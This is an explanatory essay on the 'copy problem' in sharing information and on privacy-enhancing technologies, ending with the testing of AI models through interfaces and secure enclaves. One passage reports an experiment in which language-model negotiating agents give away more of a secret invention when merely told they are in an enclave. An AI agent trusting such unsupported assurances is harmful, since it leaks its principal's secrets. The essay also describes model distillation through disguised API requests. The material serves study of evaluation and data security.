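# The copy problem: why shared information cannot be called back, and what structured transparency offers instead

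## What the copy problem is and why its authors call it unsolvable

The copy problem is the loss of control that comes with sharing information. Once a recipient holds a copy of a document, a data set or a piece of software, the sender has no technical means of limiting what the recipient does with it or who gets it next. The name comes from "Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency", a paper that Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe posted in December 2020. The paper grew out of conversations around the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it.

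The paper exists in two versions. A heavy revision in March 2024 added four authors, Teddy Collins, Eric Drexler, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, all of whom were thanked in the 2020 version. Drexler had suggested the term "structured transparency", which means arranging an information flow so that agreed parties learn agreed things for agreed uses, and nothing more. The revision is also blunter about the difficulty of controlling shared information. In 2020 the authors wrote that sharing research data makes it "extremely difficult" to control what recipients do with it. In the 2024 abstract the copy problem is "not solvable", which is a claim about information as such, although the introduction to the same version has the milder "cannot presently be solved", which is a claim about today's tools.

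Someone who shares a copy of information loses technical control over it. *Limitations of Information Flows*, a teaching text from OpenMined, gives the example of someone who gives away a copy of an mp3 file or a document and from then on has to trust the recipient. Contracts, reputations and privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR still constrain the recipient, well enough that hospitals and companies exchange sensitive files under contract every day. But these constraints make misuse riskier, not impossible, and they mostly apply after it has happened. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) notes that an injured party has to detect the misuse, gather evidence, go to court and show harm. With something as intangible as an idea, that would in principle mean monitoring every use anyone could make of it.

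The copy problem begins once a sender has given a file to someone she chose. Passwords and encryption can stop thieves, but they don't solve this problem, because the recipient is meant to have the file. The problem is also distinct from the economists' observation that using information does not exhaust it, so a thousand people can apply a recipe as easily as one. Many people can use information without its owner losing control of it, for example when an archive answers their questions but never releases its records.

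### The decision to share

In the 2024 introduction, Trask and colleagues describe sharing as a wager in which each potential collaborator guesses how likely the others are to misuse the data and how much harm that would cause, whether through lost privacy, legal liability, competitive damage or bad publicity. The collaboration goes ahead only if every party expects the benefit to exceed the harm.

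The risk of misuse can prevent worthwhile sharing even when nobody would have misused the information. Suppose a firm must share a file with nine partners for a project worth 800,000 dollars to it. It puts the chance of misuse by each partner at 2% and would lose 5 million dollars each time. Its expected loss is 9 × 0.02 × 5 million, or 900,000 dollars, so it turns down the project. Yet if the nine risks are independent, there is an 83% chance that no partner would have misused the file.

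The introduction also gives the number of sharing relationships. If each of n parties has to share with all the others, there are n(n−1), because every pair counts once in each direction. The table adds an illustration in which each relationship has an independent 1% chance that the party giving the data refuses, and a single refusal ends the project.

| Parties | Sharing relationships | Chance that all go ahead |
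|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 380 | 0.02 |

The steep fall depends on assuming that refusals are independent, which favors the argument. In practice, refusals cluster, because a hospital with a strict legal department will probably refuse everyone. If each party made one decision for all its partners, again with a 1% chance of refusal, the probability that all twenty would go ahead is 0.82. Many projects also don't need every member to share with every other.

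A central holder sharply reduces the number of transfers, to twenty for twenty parties. But the holder sees everything, and so does anyone who inspects the holder. An overseer who looks at the information can also misuse it, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem ("recursive enforcement" in 2024). They name two other problems that make the copy problem worse. In the bundling problem, a needed fact cannot be shared or trusted without other facts attached to it. In the edit problem, a recipient cannot tell whether an earlier holder altered the information.

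OpenMined's position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) has since applied the idea to machine learning. Data owners lose control of a data set when they give a model's operator a copy for training, and developers face the same problem when they hand over a model. The paper estimates that the data owners cannot or will not release for training amounts to a million times what developers now use. This is only a loose measure of how much data the copy problem keeps out of training, because the paper's figures for human writing consist largely of email and instant messages, which few people would offer on any terms.

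### The seller's version

Economists encountered the problem nearly sixty years earlier, in the market for inventions. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that the owner of information cannot simply sell it on the open market, since any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and destroy the seller's monopoly. He also described a "fundamental paradox" for the buyer: he cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost".

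Stephenson and colleagues put this into a small model. A seller has an invention of value ω and can realise only a fraction α₀ of that value on her own. To interest an investor, she discloses a part of it, worth d. He ends up with d − P if he pays a price P, but with d if he uses what she has told him without paying. He is better off not paying any positive price, so he does not pay. She foresees this, discloses nothing and keeps α₀ω, and the investment that would have made both of them better off never takes place. As evidence of this pattern outside the model, Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Dushnitsky and Shaver of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which many relationships failed to form because founders may have feared imitation.

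Arrow's paradox is narrower than the copy problem. It concerns a sale, and it would disappear if the buyer could inspect the information safely before buying. The copy problem also arises when hospitals pool records without charge, and it persists after an honest buyer has paid, because the buyer can still pass the information on.

Arrow accepted that a seller with secure property rights in the use of her information would face no paradox, but he thought such rights could be "only a partial barrier", because it is hard to say where one item of information ends and another begins. His example was the discovery that a metal resists high heat. Anyone who uses the metal for that property is using the discovery, and a patent might cover that use. But an inventor who hears of the discovery and starts testing chemically related metals is also using it, and patent law would have to be "unimaginably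 complex and subtle" to charge him for that.

### The argument for impossibility

Trask and colleagues assert the impossibility more than they argue for it; the 2024 introduction gives it a parenthesis. Spelled out, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. To use information, the recipient needs a copy that he can read.
2. Whatever he can read, he can duplicate.
3. The sender can neither reach the duplicates nor obtain proof that they are gone.

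If all three hold, control ends at the handover, and any solution has to break one of them.

The entertainment industry has spent decades trying to separate reading from copying. It uses digital rights management, or DRM, which is technology that lets a customer play a film or a song while blocking copies. The customer's device has to decrypt the film to show it, so the customer holds both the locked file and the key. Once one customer breaks the protection or films the screen, an unprotected copy can circulate without limit. OpenMined adds that computers work by making copies, so software that forbids only the unwanted ones has to be extremely invasive. DRM does slow down casual copying, which may be enough for a studio that earns most of its money in a film's first weeks, but a single leak is enough to destroy the confidentiality of a medical record.

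In the 2020 version, Trask and colleagues went further. Citing Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against DRM, they remarked that the copy problem arguably should not be solved. One reason, according to OpenMined, is that although anyone who stores a person's data can copy it, that person can also copy whatever he stores. This protects some of his freedoms, such as keeping a backup or keeping evidence against an employer. DRM hands control over people's own devices to a central authority.

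That objection is in tension with the claim of impossibility, because it matters only if locks on copying could work at least partly, for example if every computer on sale refused to duplicate a marked file. The premise that anything readable can be copied therefore depends partly on the political fact that people own general-purpose computers and may run what they like on them. If computers were locked, people could still copy information with cameras or from memory, but this would take far longer for a database of ten million records than for a single formula.

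### Quantum exceptions

Quantum physics offers a cleaner exception. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) contrasts quantum states with classical information, which anyone who can read it can copy as often as they like. Nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it. This opens the way to proving that information has been deleted, which is impossible with an ordinary file.

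Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, showed how. Alice sends Bob a string of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Each carries a random bit in one of two forms, called the computational and the Hadamard basis, and measuring a qubit in the wrong basis gives a random answer and destroys the bit it held. Bob does not know which qubits are in which form. Alice uses the bits in the computational basis to mask her message. To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends her the results, an ordinary string of bits that serves as his deletion certificate. Alice checks the results for the qubits she prepared in the Hadamard basis. If they are right, Bob has almost certainly made the measurement, which destroyed the bits that masked the message. The proof rests on an uncertainty relation. For n qubits, Bob's uncertainty about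 the masking bits and the uncertainty left in his certificate add up to at least n, so the better the certificate, the less he can know about the mask.

Broadbent and Islam note in a footnote that Alice must withhold the decryption key until Bob has sent his certificate. If he had both the key and the qubits, he could read the message and still produce a convincing proof that he had deleted it. The guarantee therefore covers only information that the recipient has never read. Broadbent and Islam compare this to someone returning a locked safe without ever having had the key. Alice is also, in the words of *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), "not actually forcing Bob to delete the ciphertext". She only ensures that he cannot both convince her of the deletion and learn the message.

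Broadbent and Islam suggest using the scheme for Europe's right to be forgotten, with people giving organisations their data encrypted this way. An organisation could do little with the data while holding it in this form, and the two leave to future research a version that allows useful work on the encrypted data. Their scheme was also single-use, and only the sender could check the certificate. Cryptographers have since extended it, and *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) includes a construction in which anyone with a public key can verify the deletion. But this work is still theoretical, and it cannot call back data that someone has already read.

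Aaronson's own proposal, quantum copy-protection, is for programs. It would give the owner a quantum state that runs a program but can't be used to make more working copies. Copy-protection can't help if a user can work out what the program does by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs, because he can then write his own version. For other programs, Aaronson proved that protection is possible relative to a quantum oracle, an idealised black box that all parties can consult, but only against pirates who more than double the number of copies. Without the oracle, he had candidate schemes for a very simple family, programs that recognise one secret password, but no proof that they were secure under any standard assumption. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) reports that Ananth and La Placa later built, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a program that can't be learned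 from its behaviour but can't be copy-protected either.

Storage is another obstacle, because when Aaronson wrote, qubits kept their state for seconds or at most minutes in laboratory conditions. But better memory would not extend copy-protection to the case that concerns Trask and colleagues. A protected program still shows its answers on a screen, and once a doctor has read a patient's diagnosis, it is classical information that can be copied.

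### Agents that forget

The remaining premise is that the recipient needs a readable copy. This is hard to deny for a human buyer, and *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) points out that nobody can selectively erase a human memory after a negotiation has failed. However, a buyer could send software to read the information, then wipe the software afterwards.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market on this idea. Agents running on language models had questions to answer and a budget to spend, and other agents sold passages from 725 research papers. The buying agent read the full passage before deciding, then forgot it if it declined to buy. GPT-4 bought the passage known to contain the answer, and nothing else, 17% more often than when it saw only titles. Llama 2 did so 18% more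 often, but the gain for GPT-3.5 was under 5%. Agents that could read passages first also tended to produce better answers for the same money. The experiment could not test whether a seller should believe that buyers forgot what they declined. The marketplace controlled the buyers' memory, and sellers had to trust it to erase the passages.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) adds an imaginary pill to standard game theory. A player who takes it can no longer distinguish situations he could distinguish before, and the other players see him take it. The pill resolves Arrow's paradox, because the buyer can inspect the information and agree to forget it if he does not buy. It works because the others can see him take it. In reality, a person cannot prove that he has forgotten something, and a program may keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it.

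Stephenson and colleagues propose using a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeds data encrypted in memory, even from the machine's operator. Inside it, the seller's agent reveals the invention, the buyer's agent assesses it, and the two bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either declines, it deletes the session. In the model, the seller now discloses everything and receives (1 + α₀)/2 of the invention's value, where α₀ is the share she could have realised on her own, so a seller who could have realised 40% receives 70%. She still cannot track down stray copies, but she can trust the deletion because she knows which program handled the only copy the buyer's side ever had, and that the program let nothing out.

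All this assumes that the enclave is secure, but Schlegel and Sun list several published attacks that extract secrets from such hardware by observing its timing or memory access patterns. Stephenson and colleagues respond by limiting the value of the secret and splitting it among enclaves from different providers, so that k providers would have to collude to read it. If each breach has a probability p of being detected and a provider who is caught pays a penalty C, they put the largest value the arrangement can protect at kC[1 − (1 − p)^k]/(1 − p)^k. With three colluders and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, that is 21 times the penalty. A seller whose secret is worth more than this limit should reveal only part of it.

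The agents are also a weak point. Bottazzi and Park asked ten language models to play the seller's agent and had one of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, score from 0 to 1 how much of the invention each reply gave away. With no enclave, the average was 0.30. It rose to 0.45 when the prompt simply stated that the conversation was taking place in an enclave, and to 0.47 when the agents also received a valid attestation, the hardware's signed statement of exactly which software an enclave is running. The models reacted very differently to the attestation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more after receiving it, while GPT-4o disclosed far less. When the attestation failed, all ten disclosed much less, and the average fell to 0.09. The enclave and its attestations were simulated, and disclosure is an imperfect measure of what a model takes to be safe. Still, these agents gave an unsupported assurance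 nearly as much weight as evidence, which is a weakness in a negotiator entrusted with trade secrets.

Even with perfect hardware and sensible agents, the protection covers only the buyer's inspection of the invention. When a deal goes through, the buyer receives the invention in readable form and can reproduce it at little or no cost, like the buyer Arrow described in 1962.

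## What privacy-enhancing technologies can do about it

The buyer of an invention ends up with a copy because he wants the invention itself. Many people who ask for data, though, want only an answer that can be computed from it, and Trask and colleagues build their strategy on this. They try to reduce what the recipient can copy, which leaves the copy problem itself unsolved. In an example from the 2020 version, a researcher wants to know the mean weight of newborns in a city. The hospitals could send her their birth records, or they could calculate the mean themselves and send her only that. She can then share the mean with anyone, but the hospitals still have the only copies of the records.

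Privacy-enhancing technologies, or PETs, let people compute on data, prove facts about it or publish results from it without revealing the data itself. They help most when the answer is much smaller than the data behind it. They don't help when someone has to see the data, as a surgeon has to see her patient's scan.

### Why people ask for more than the answer

The bundling, edit and recursive oversight problems lead people to share more data, or share it with more people, than a task requires. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the bundling problem with a driving licence. A barman needs to know whether a customer is old enough to drink, but the licence also shows him her name, height and address. She can't cut out the date of birth and show him only that, because he needs the rest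 of the card to believe it. Some bundles are artificial, such as OpenMined's example of websites that demand an email address before they show an article. Cryptography won't change that, because the website wants the address.

The edit problem can be just as ordinary. A clinic facing a negligence claim could delete a line from a patient's notes before sending them to her new doctor, who would have no way of noticing.

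An independent inspector could deal with both problems by looking at everything and telling each side only what it needs to know. But this creates the recursive oversight problem, which OpenMined illustrates with a student who uses medical records for research. If the records are on his own computer, his supervisor is unlikely to find out that he has shared them. If she instead keeps them on her machine and watches what he does there, she can misuse them, so the university has to watch her, and someone has to watch the university. Governments handle the same problem by dividing power, which is harder to do with a file on one machine.

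### Appropriate flows and five capabilities

Before choosing tools, people have to decide which flows of information they want. Trask and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In Bluemke and colleagues' summary of the theory, people care most about whether information flows appropriately for its setting, and less about restricting access as such. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her test results with a specialist, but she would be outraged if he discussed them with her employer.

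Contextual integrity is about who should learn what, and for which purposes. Trask and colleagues separate these ends from the means of achieving them and divide the means into five capabilities.

| Capability | What it guarantees | Problems it eases | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process information cannot read it | Copy, bundling, recursive oversight | Secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, secure enclaves |
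| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back to the hidden inputs | Bundling | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The inputs came from the stated source | Edit, bundling | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The result came from the agreed computation | Edit, recursive oversight | Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the flow without the agreed approvals | Recursive oversight | Secret sharing, contracts |

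Few information flows need all five components of structured transparency. In 2020, Trask and colleagues judged that an energy company analysing smart-meter readings could do without input or output verification, because nobody would gain by falsifying the data. However, a household billed by its meter readings might gain by falsifying them.

### Proving one fact from a record

A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a document with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing a single character of the document makes the check fail. This solves the edit problem as long as the signer and the holder are different people. A clinic that both signs and stores its notes can sign the edited version, unless the patient kept a signed copy after each visit.

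An ordinary signature makes bundling worse, however, because it covers the whole document and becomes invalid if the owner removes a line. Selective disclosure avoids this problem. The licensing authority pairs each fact about the driver with a long random number, computes a short fingerprint of each pair, and signs the list of fingerprints. At a bar, the driver shows the signed list, the single fact "over 18" and its random number. The barman recomputes that fingerprint and finds it on the list. He learns nothing from the other fingerprints, and the random numbers prevent him from working out her date of birth by trying all 30,000 or so candidates.

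A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The customer can prove that she holds a signed date of birth more than eighteen years in the past, even if the authority never prepared an "over 18" entry. She can also make a fresh proof for every bar, so that two bars cannot match their records. Neither method shows that she is the person the licence describes, so the barman still needs a photograph or some other link between the licence and its owner. Both methods also depend on the authority having signed a correct record.

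A signature on data also cannot authenticate an answer computed from it, such as an analysis sold by a broker. Munilla Garrido, Sedlmeir and colleagues (2021), who point this out in *Revealing the Landscape of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Context of Data Markets*, suggest zero-knowledge proofs that cover both the data and the computation. An auditor could use the same approach to run agreed tests for fraud on a company's accounts and learn only the results, which would remove much of the danger in having an auditor. But the auditor would miss an unusual invoice that none of the tests was designed to catch.

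### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data while each keeps its own data hidden. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 30 and 7 patients with a rare disease and want the total. They agree to work modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of every sum. Each hospital splits its number into three shares, choosing two at random and setting the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

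| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 55 | 81 | 76 | 12 |
| B's number | 17 | 62 | 51 | 30 |
| C's number | 40 | 25 | 42 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 68 | 69 | 49 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals add up to 149, so the answer, modulo 100, is 49. If the true total could reach 100, the hospitals would need a larger modulus. Hospital A has seen only one of B's three shares, which is 17. The other two could add up to anything from 0 to 99 modulo 100, so every possible value of B's number remains equally likely. Even two of the three shares reveal nothing about it. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) describes the same three-party protocol and suggests using it to total a company's salaries or the votes in an election.

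Secret sharing can handle more than sums. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), two servers hold the number 5 as shares of 201 and 60, modulo 256. To compute 3x + 2, each server triples its own share and one of them adds 2. Without exchanging any messages, they get 93 and 180, which add up to 17 modulo 256. Multiplying two secret numbers does require messages, and long calculations contain many such multiplications, which is why Bluemke and colleagues describe multi-party computation as heavy on network traffic. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation directly on encrypted data, needs fewer messages but far more computing.

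The shares also divide control over the data. Hospital C can block any calculation on its number by refusing to take part. Other schemes set a threshold, where any t + 1 shares are enough to recover the secret but t shares reveal nothing. *Privacy-Preserving Maximum Matching on General Graphs* (2022) uses such a scheme to match kidney donors with patients. Data owners could require, for example, three of five trustees to agree before anyone learns anything, though those three could also conspire to read all the data.

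The hospitals' protocol leaves two gaps. First, it doesn't stop a hospital from entering a false number; that requires input verification. Second, everyone learns the total, 49, and can copy it freely. A and B can also pool their numbers and subtract them from the total to find the third hospital's: 49 − 12 − 30 = 7. The protocol has still worked as designed, because secure computation guarantees only that the parties learn nothing beyond their own inputs, the output and whatever they can deduce from the two.

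### Limiting what an answer gives away

Differential privacy limits such deductions by adding random noise to the answer. The idea, which dates from 2006, is that a result should come out nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) gives the formal version. Take a randomised procedure M, any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if

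Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. With an epsilon of 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with someone's record as without it. An attacker who thought it 50% likely that that person was in the data could become at most 73% sure. With an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is about 52%.

The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, where the sensitivity is the most one record can change the answer. One patient changes a count by 1, so with an epsilon of 1 the hospitals would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and might publish 50.2. When A and B subtract their own numbers, they get 8.2. They still learn that C has roughly seven patients, but they can't be confident that any particular person is among them. Hiding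 C's number as a whole would take much more noise. If C might have had up to 30 patients, the standard deviation would have to be about 42, making a total of 49 useless.

Repeated questions weaken the protection. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, imagines an employer who sees how many staff are receiving cancer treatment and notices that the count rose on the day a certain employee went to a medical appointment. Noise on each count would blur the difference, but the epsilons of separate releases add up. Ten releases at an epsilon of 1 give a total of 10, and an attacker who started at 50% could in the worst case become 99.995% sure. The data holder therefore needs a budget for the total epsilon. To publish 100 counts with a total epsilon of 1, they would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to each count. Steinke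 proves that simple addition gives the best possible worst-case bound, unless the data holder accepts a tiny probability of failure, which allows a better one.

People can run any calculation on a published differentially private result, as often as they like, without weakening its privacy guarantee, provided they don't go back to the original data. This is called the post-processing property. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) calls the guarantee future-proof because it holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and against information that comes to light later.

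Older methods of anonymisation offer no such assurance. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released medical data on state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid 20 dollars for a list of voters and matched it with the medical data by sex, postcode and date of birth. She identified the governor's medical records and sent them to him. Copies of the agency's data revealed more once someone combined them with another list.

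Munilla Garrido and colleagues write that anonymisation, including differential privacy, does not solve the copy problem, since buyers can replicate the protected data. This claim and the previous one are both correct because they concern different risks. Post-processing limits what all the copies together can reveal about one person, so further copies add little to a patient's risk. A company that sells statistics is concerned about resale, because its product is the result itself and a customer can resell a noisy table as easily as an exact one. For that problem, Munilla Garrido and colleagues look to secure computation, which lets a company sell answers one at a time and keep the data scarce.

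The two kinds of tool also depend on each other. Someone has to add the noise, and normally that person sees the exact figures first. People can instead add noise to their own data. Fioretto and colleagues describe a survey method from 1965 in which each respondent secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on tails, and on heads flips again to choose between yes and no. Nobody has to trust the surveyor, but the combined noise makes the estimate less accurate. With 10,000 respondents, the estimated number of people with the sensitive trait has a standard error of about 87. A trusted official adding noise to the exact count could achieve the same epsilon, about 1.1, with an error of 1.3. If the respondents' devices instead computed the total jointly and added the noise inside the computation, the result could be about as accurate without any official seeing the answers.

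Yet when Munilla Garrido and colleagues surveyed markets for data from sensors and other connected devices, they found few that combined the two. Only 2 of the 25 market architectures in their main sample, which ran to July 2020, used both, and none of the 12 trading schemes did.

### A pilot with cancer records

A recent British pilot does combine them. The Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025) describes how England's cancer registry and the US National Cancer Institute set out to study childhood tumours so rare that some affect fewer than two children per million each year. Approved queries run behind each institution's firewall and produce only totals. A secure enclave decrypts these totals and adds them, so neither side sees the other's figures. The system then adds Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1 to each cell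 of the combined table and hides any result below 5.

With only two partners, the enclave would protect little by itself, since either side could subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. Most of the protection for patients comes from the noise. But the noise distorts small counts proportionally more, so it most affects the rarest diseases, which most need pooled data. An error of one or two matters in a group of six children. The epsilon also applies to each cell separately. A child falls into only one cell of a table that sorts patients by age, but she reappears in the tables for region and tumour type, and each further table adds to her total privacy loss.

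The clearest gain so far is speed. The English registry took about two months to complete checks that usually take over a year for an international project. When the service reported in October 2025, the researchers had not yet produced real statistics, so the pilot is better evidence of how quickly institutions will approve such a system than of what doctors can learn from it.

Publishing the value of epsilon helped the people who had to approve the pilot discuss the risk in concrete terms. Not every supplier is so open. NIST, the American standards agency, considers differential privacy relatively mature but warns that it lacks standards. It wrote its 2025 guidelines to help customers judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

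### When the answer does the harm

None of these guarantees covers what people do with a correct answer. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premiums. Differential privacy does not count this as a violation, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. This limit is sensible for statisticians, who could otherwise publish nothing, but it also excludes harm to smokers as a group, however large.

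Murphy and Shrishak (2026) argue in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that PETs reduce privacy to confidentiality, and that companies can use them to legitimise surveillance while leaving collective harms untouched. One of their examples is Apple's plan to detect images of child abuse by computing identifiers for photos on a user's phone and comparing them cryptographically with identifiers of known images. The design met Apple's own definition of privacy, but the matching would have worked for any list of images, and critics feared that governments would use it against political opponents. Apple dropped the plan, and its director of user privacy later said that the company could not have carried it out without "imperilling the security and privacy" of its users.

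Their other case is Google's Topics, which sorted people's Chrome browsing into subjects of interest for advertisers. It reduced the need for tracking cookies but kept the prediction of behaviour that critics had objected to. Google retired it after too few advertising companies adopted it. Murphy and Shrishak say people could reasonably call such branding "privacy washing". They add that few organisations besides the largest technology companies can afford to run modern PETs at scale, so the tools may strengthen the firms that already hold the most data.

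Trask and colleagues conceded much of this in 2020. They described a malevolent company that trains an algorithm on perfectly encrypted records of people's online activity, adds differential privacy, and uses what it learns to manipulate those people. They wrote that the tools are "morally agnostic", and anyone who promises an ideal flow of information should say whom it is ideal for.

The concession does not fully answer the objection, because PETs also change which projects go ahead. A technology that cuts approval from a year to two months for cancer research could do the same for a project that should not go ahead. Flow governance could partly remedy this. Trask and colleagues, in their smart-meter example, propose giving some control to consumer groups and privacy campaigners, who have little reason to side with the company. With secret sharing, such a group could hold a share and refuse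 to take part in a calculation it considered harmful. But the company that builds the system usually decides who gets the shares.

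## Testing AI models without handing over the model or the test

The developer of an AI model is in much the same position as the hospitals with their birth records. Outsiders want to learn something about the model, such as whether it would help someone make a weapon, and the most thorough way to find out is to examine their own copy.

Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers that the developer sets by training and that determine how the model responds. A model with 8 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or give it to someone else. A developer that publishes the weights can later delete the download page, but it can't delete the copies that others have downloaded. As Bluemke and colleagues point out, it then has no way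 to check how people use the model and no technical means of stopping dangerous uses.

### Access through an interface

Many developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and let people send questions through an interface, or API. Bluemke and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this "solves the copy and bundling problems", because outsiders can study the model without receiving the weights, and the owner can set rules and withdraw access if the model turns out to be dangerous. This is true of the weights, however many questions people send, as long as nobody steals them.

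He can still use his million answers to train a model of his own, which is called distillation. A rival company writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, records the replies, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The result is only an imitation, but the rival controls it completely. Aaronson's quantum copy-protection can't stop this either. Bluemke and colleagues recognised the risk and suggested that owners might use encryption to keep users from reverse-engineering a model from its outputs. But paying customers have to be able to read the answers, and if the answers are worth buying, a rival can often train a model on them.

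In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

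The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that the companies broke the developers' terms of use and disguised their requests, for example by using resellers that obscure who the customer is. Disguised requests weaken the advantage Bluemke and colleagues saw in interfaces, because an owner can't withdraw access from a customer it can't identify.

How much the six companies gained is harder to judge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, yet developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be well under 1% of the total. But a model can learn far more per token from a stronger model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that the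 abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

China's embassy called the White House's allegations that month "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to a Reuters report of November 2026, Chinese officials took a different line in talks in July, defending distillation as a standard technique. The accusers have their own interests, since they are the accused companies' competitors and those competitors' government. But the suspicions date back to at least 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface.

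Even if the agencies have overstated the scale of distillation, interfaces solve the copy problem only for the weights. An owner who catches a distiller can close the account, but the distiller keeps the answers it has collected and the model it has trained on them.

### The evaluator's secret

An outside evaluator also has a test to protect. If she sends it through the interface, the developer receives a readable copy of every question. The questions can then end up in the training data, perhaps because an engineer collects old conversations without noticing that some of them were a test. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores. A model that can solve 60% of the questions, but has also memorised a tenth of all the answers, would score about 64%.

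*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of contamination in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that the inflation grows with both the amount of contamination and the size of the model, which matters because the largest models are usually the ones people most want to test.

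Evaluators have other reasons to keep their tests secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions government tests that contain secret information, for instance about biological weapons, and private auditors whose business depends on their questions. Developers can sign contracts and promise to keep no logs. Google's researchers say that such safeguards have long kept outsiders' questions confidential, but an evaluator has to take this on trust, and even an honest developer can expose the questions by mistake.

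An outside evaluator could ask for the model's weights and run the test on her own machines, but the developer would then bear all the risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

When only one side has a secret, the two sides can use a simpler arrangement. The evaluator writes her analysis as a program, tests it on made-up data, and sends it to the owner, who reviews it, runs it on the real data and returns the result. OpenMined's software for this, PySyft, let outside researchers study the French video site Dailymotion without seeing its data. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

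EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, used the same software to let an outsider search more than 200,000 training documents for those relevant to three fairly benign biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The search for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents. The search for influenza found only 57%, and about four-fifths of the documents it returned were irrelevant. EleutherAI could measure this because it knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator who can't see the data would struggle to tell how much her search had missed. The owner would also see her program, and she would have to trust the owner to run it honestly on the promised data.

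### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave can protect both sides, provided each of them can check what the machine will do with its secrets before sending them. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how this works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
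2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine can't read the contents, and the chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a fingerprint of the next one before passing control to it, from the firmware up to the application. The chip's key signs the resulting list of fingerprints, which is the attestation.
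4. Each user sends the enclave a random number, which has to appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The user checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with the ones she expects, and sends her data only if they all match.

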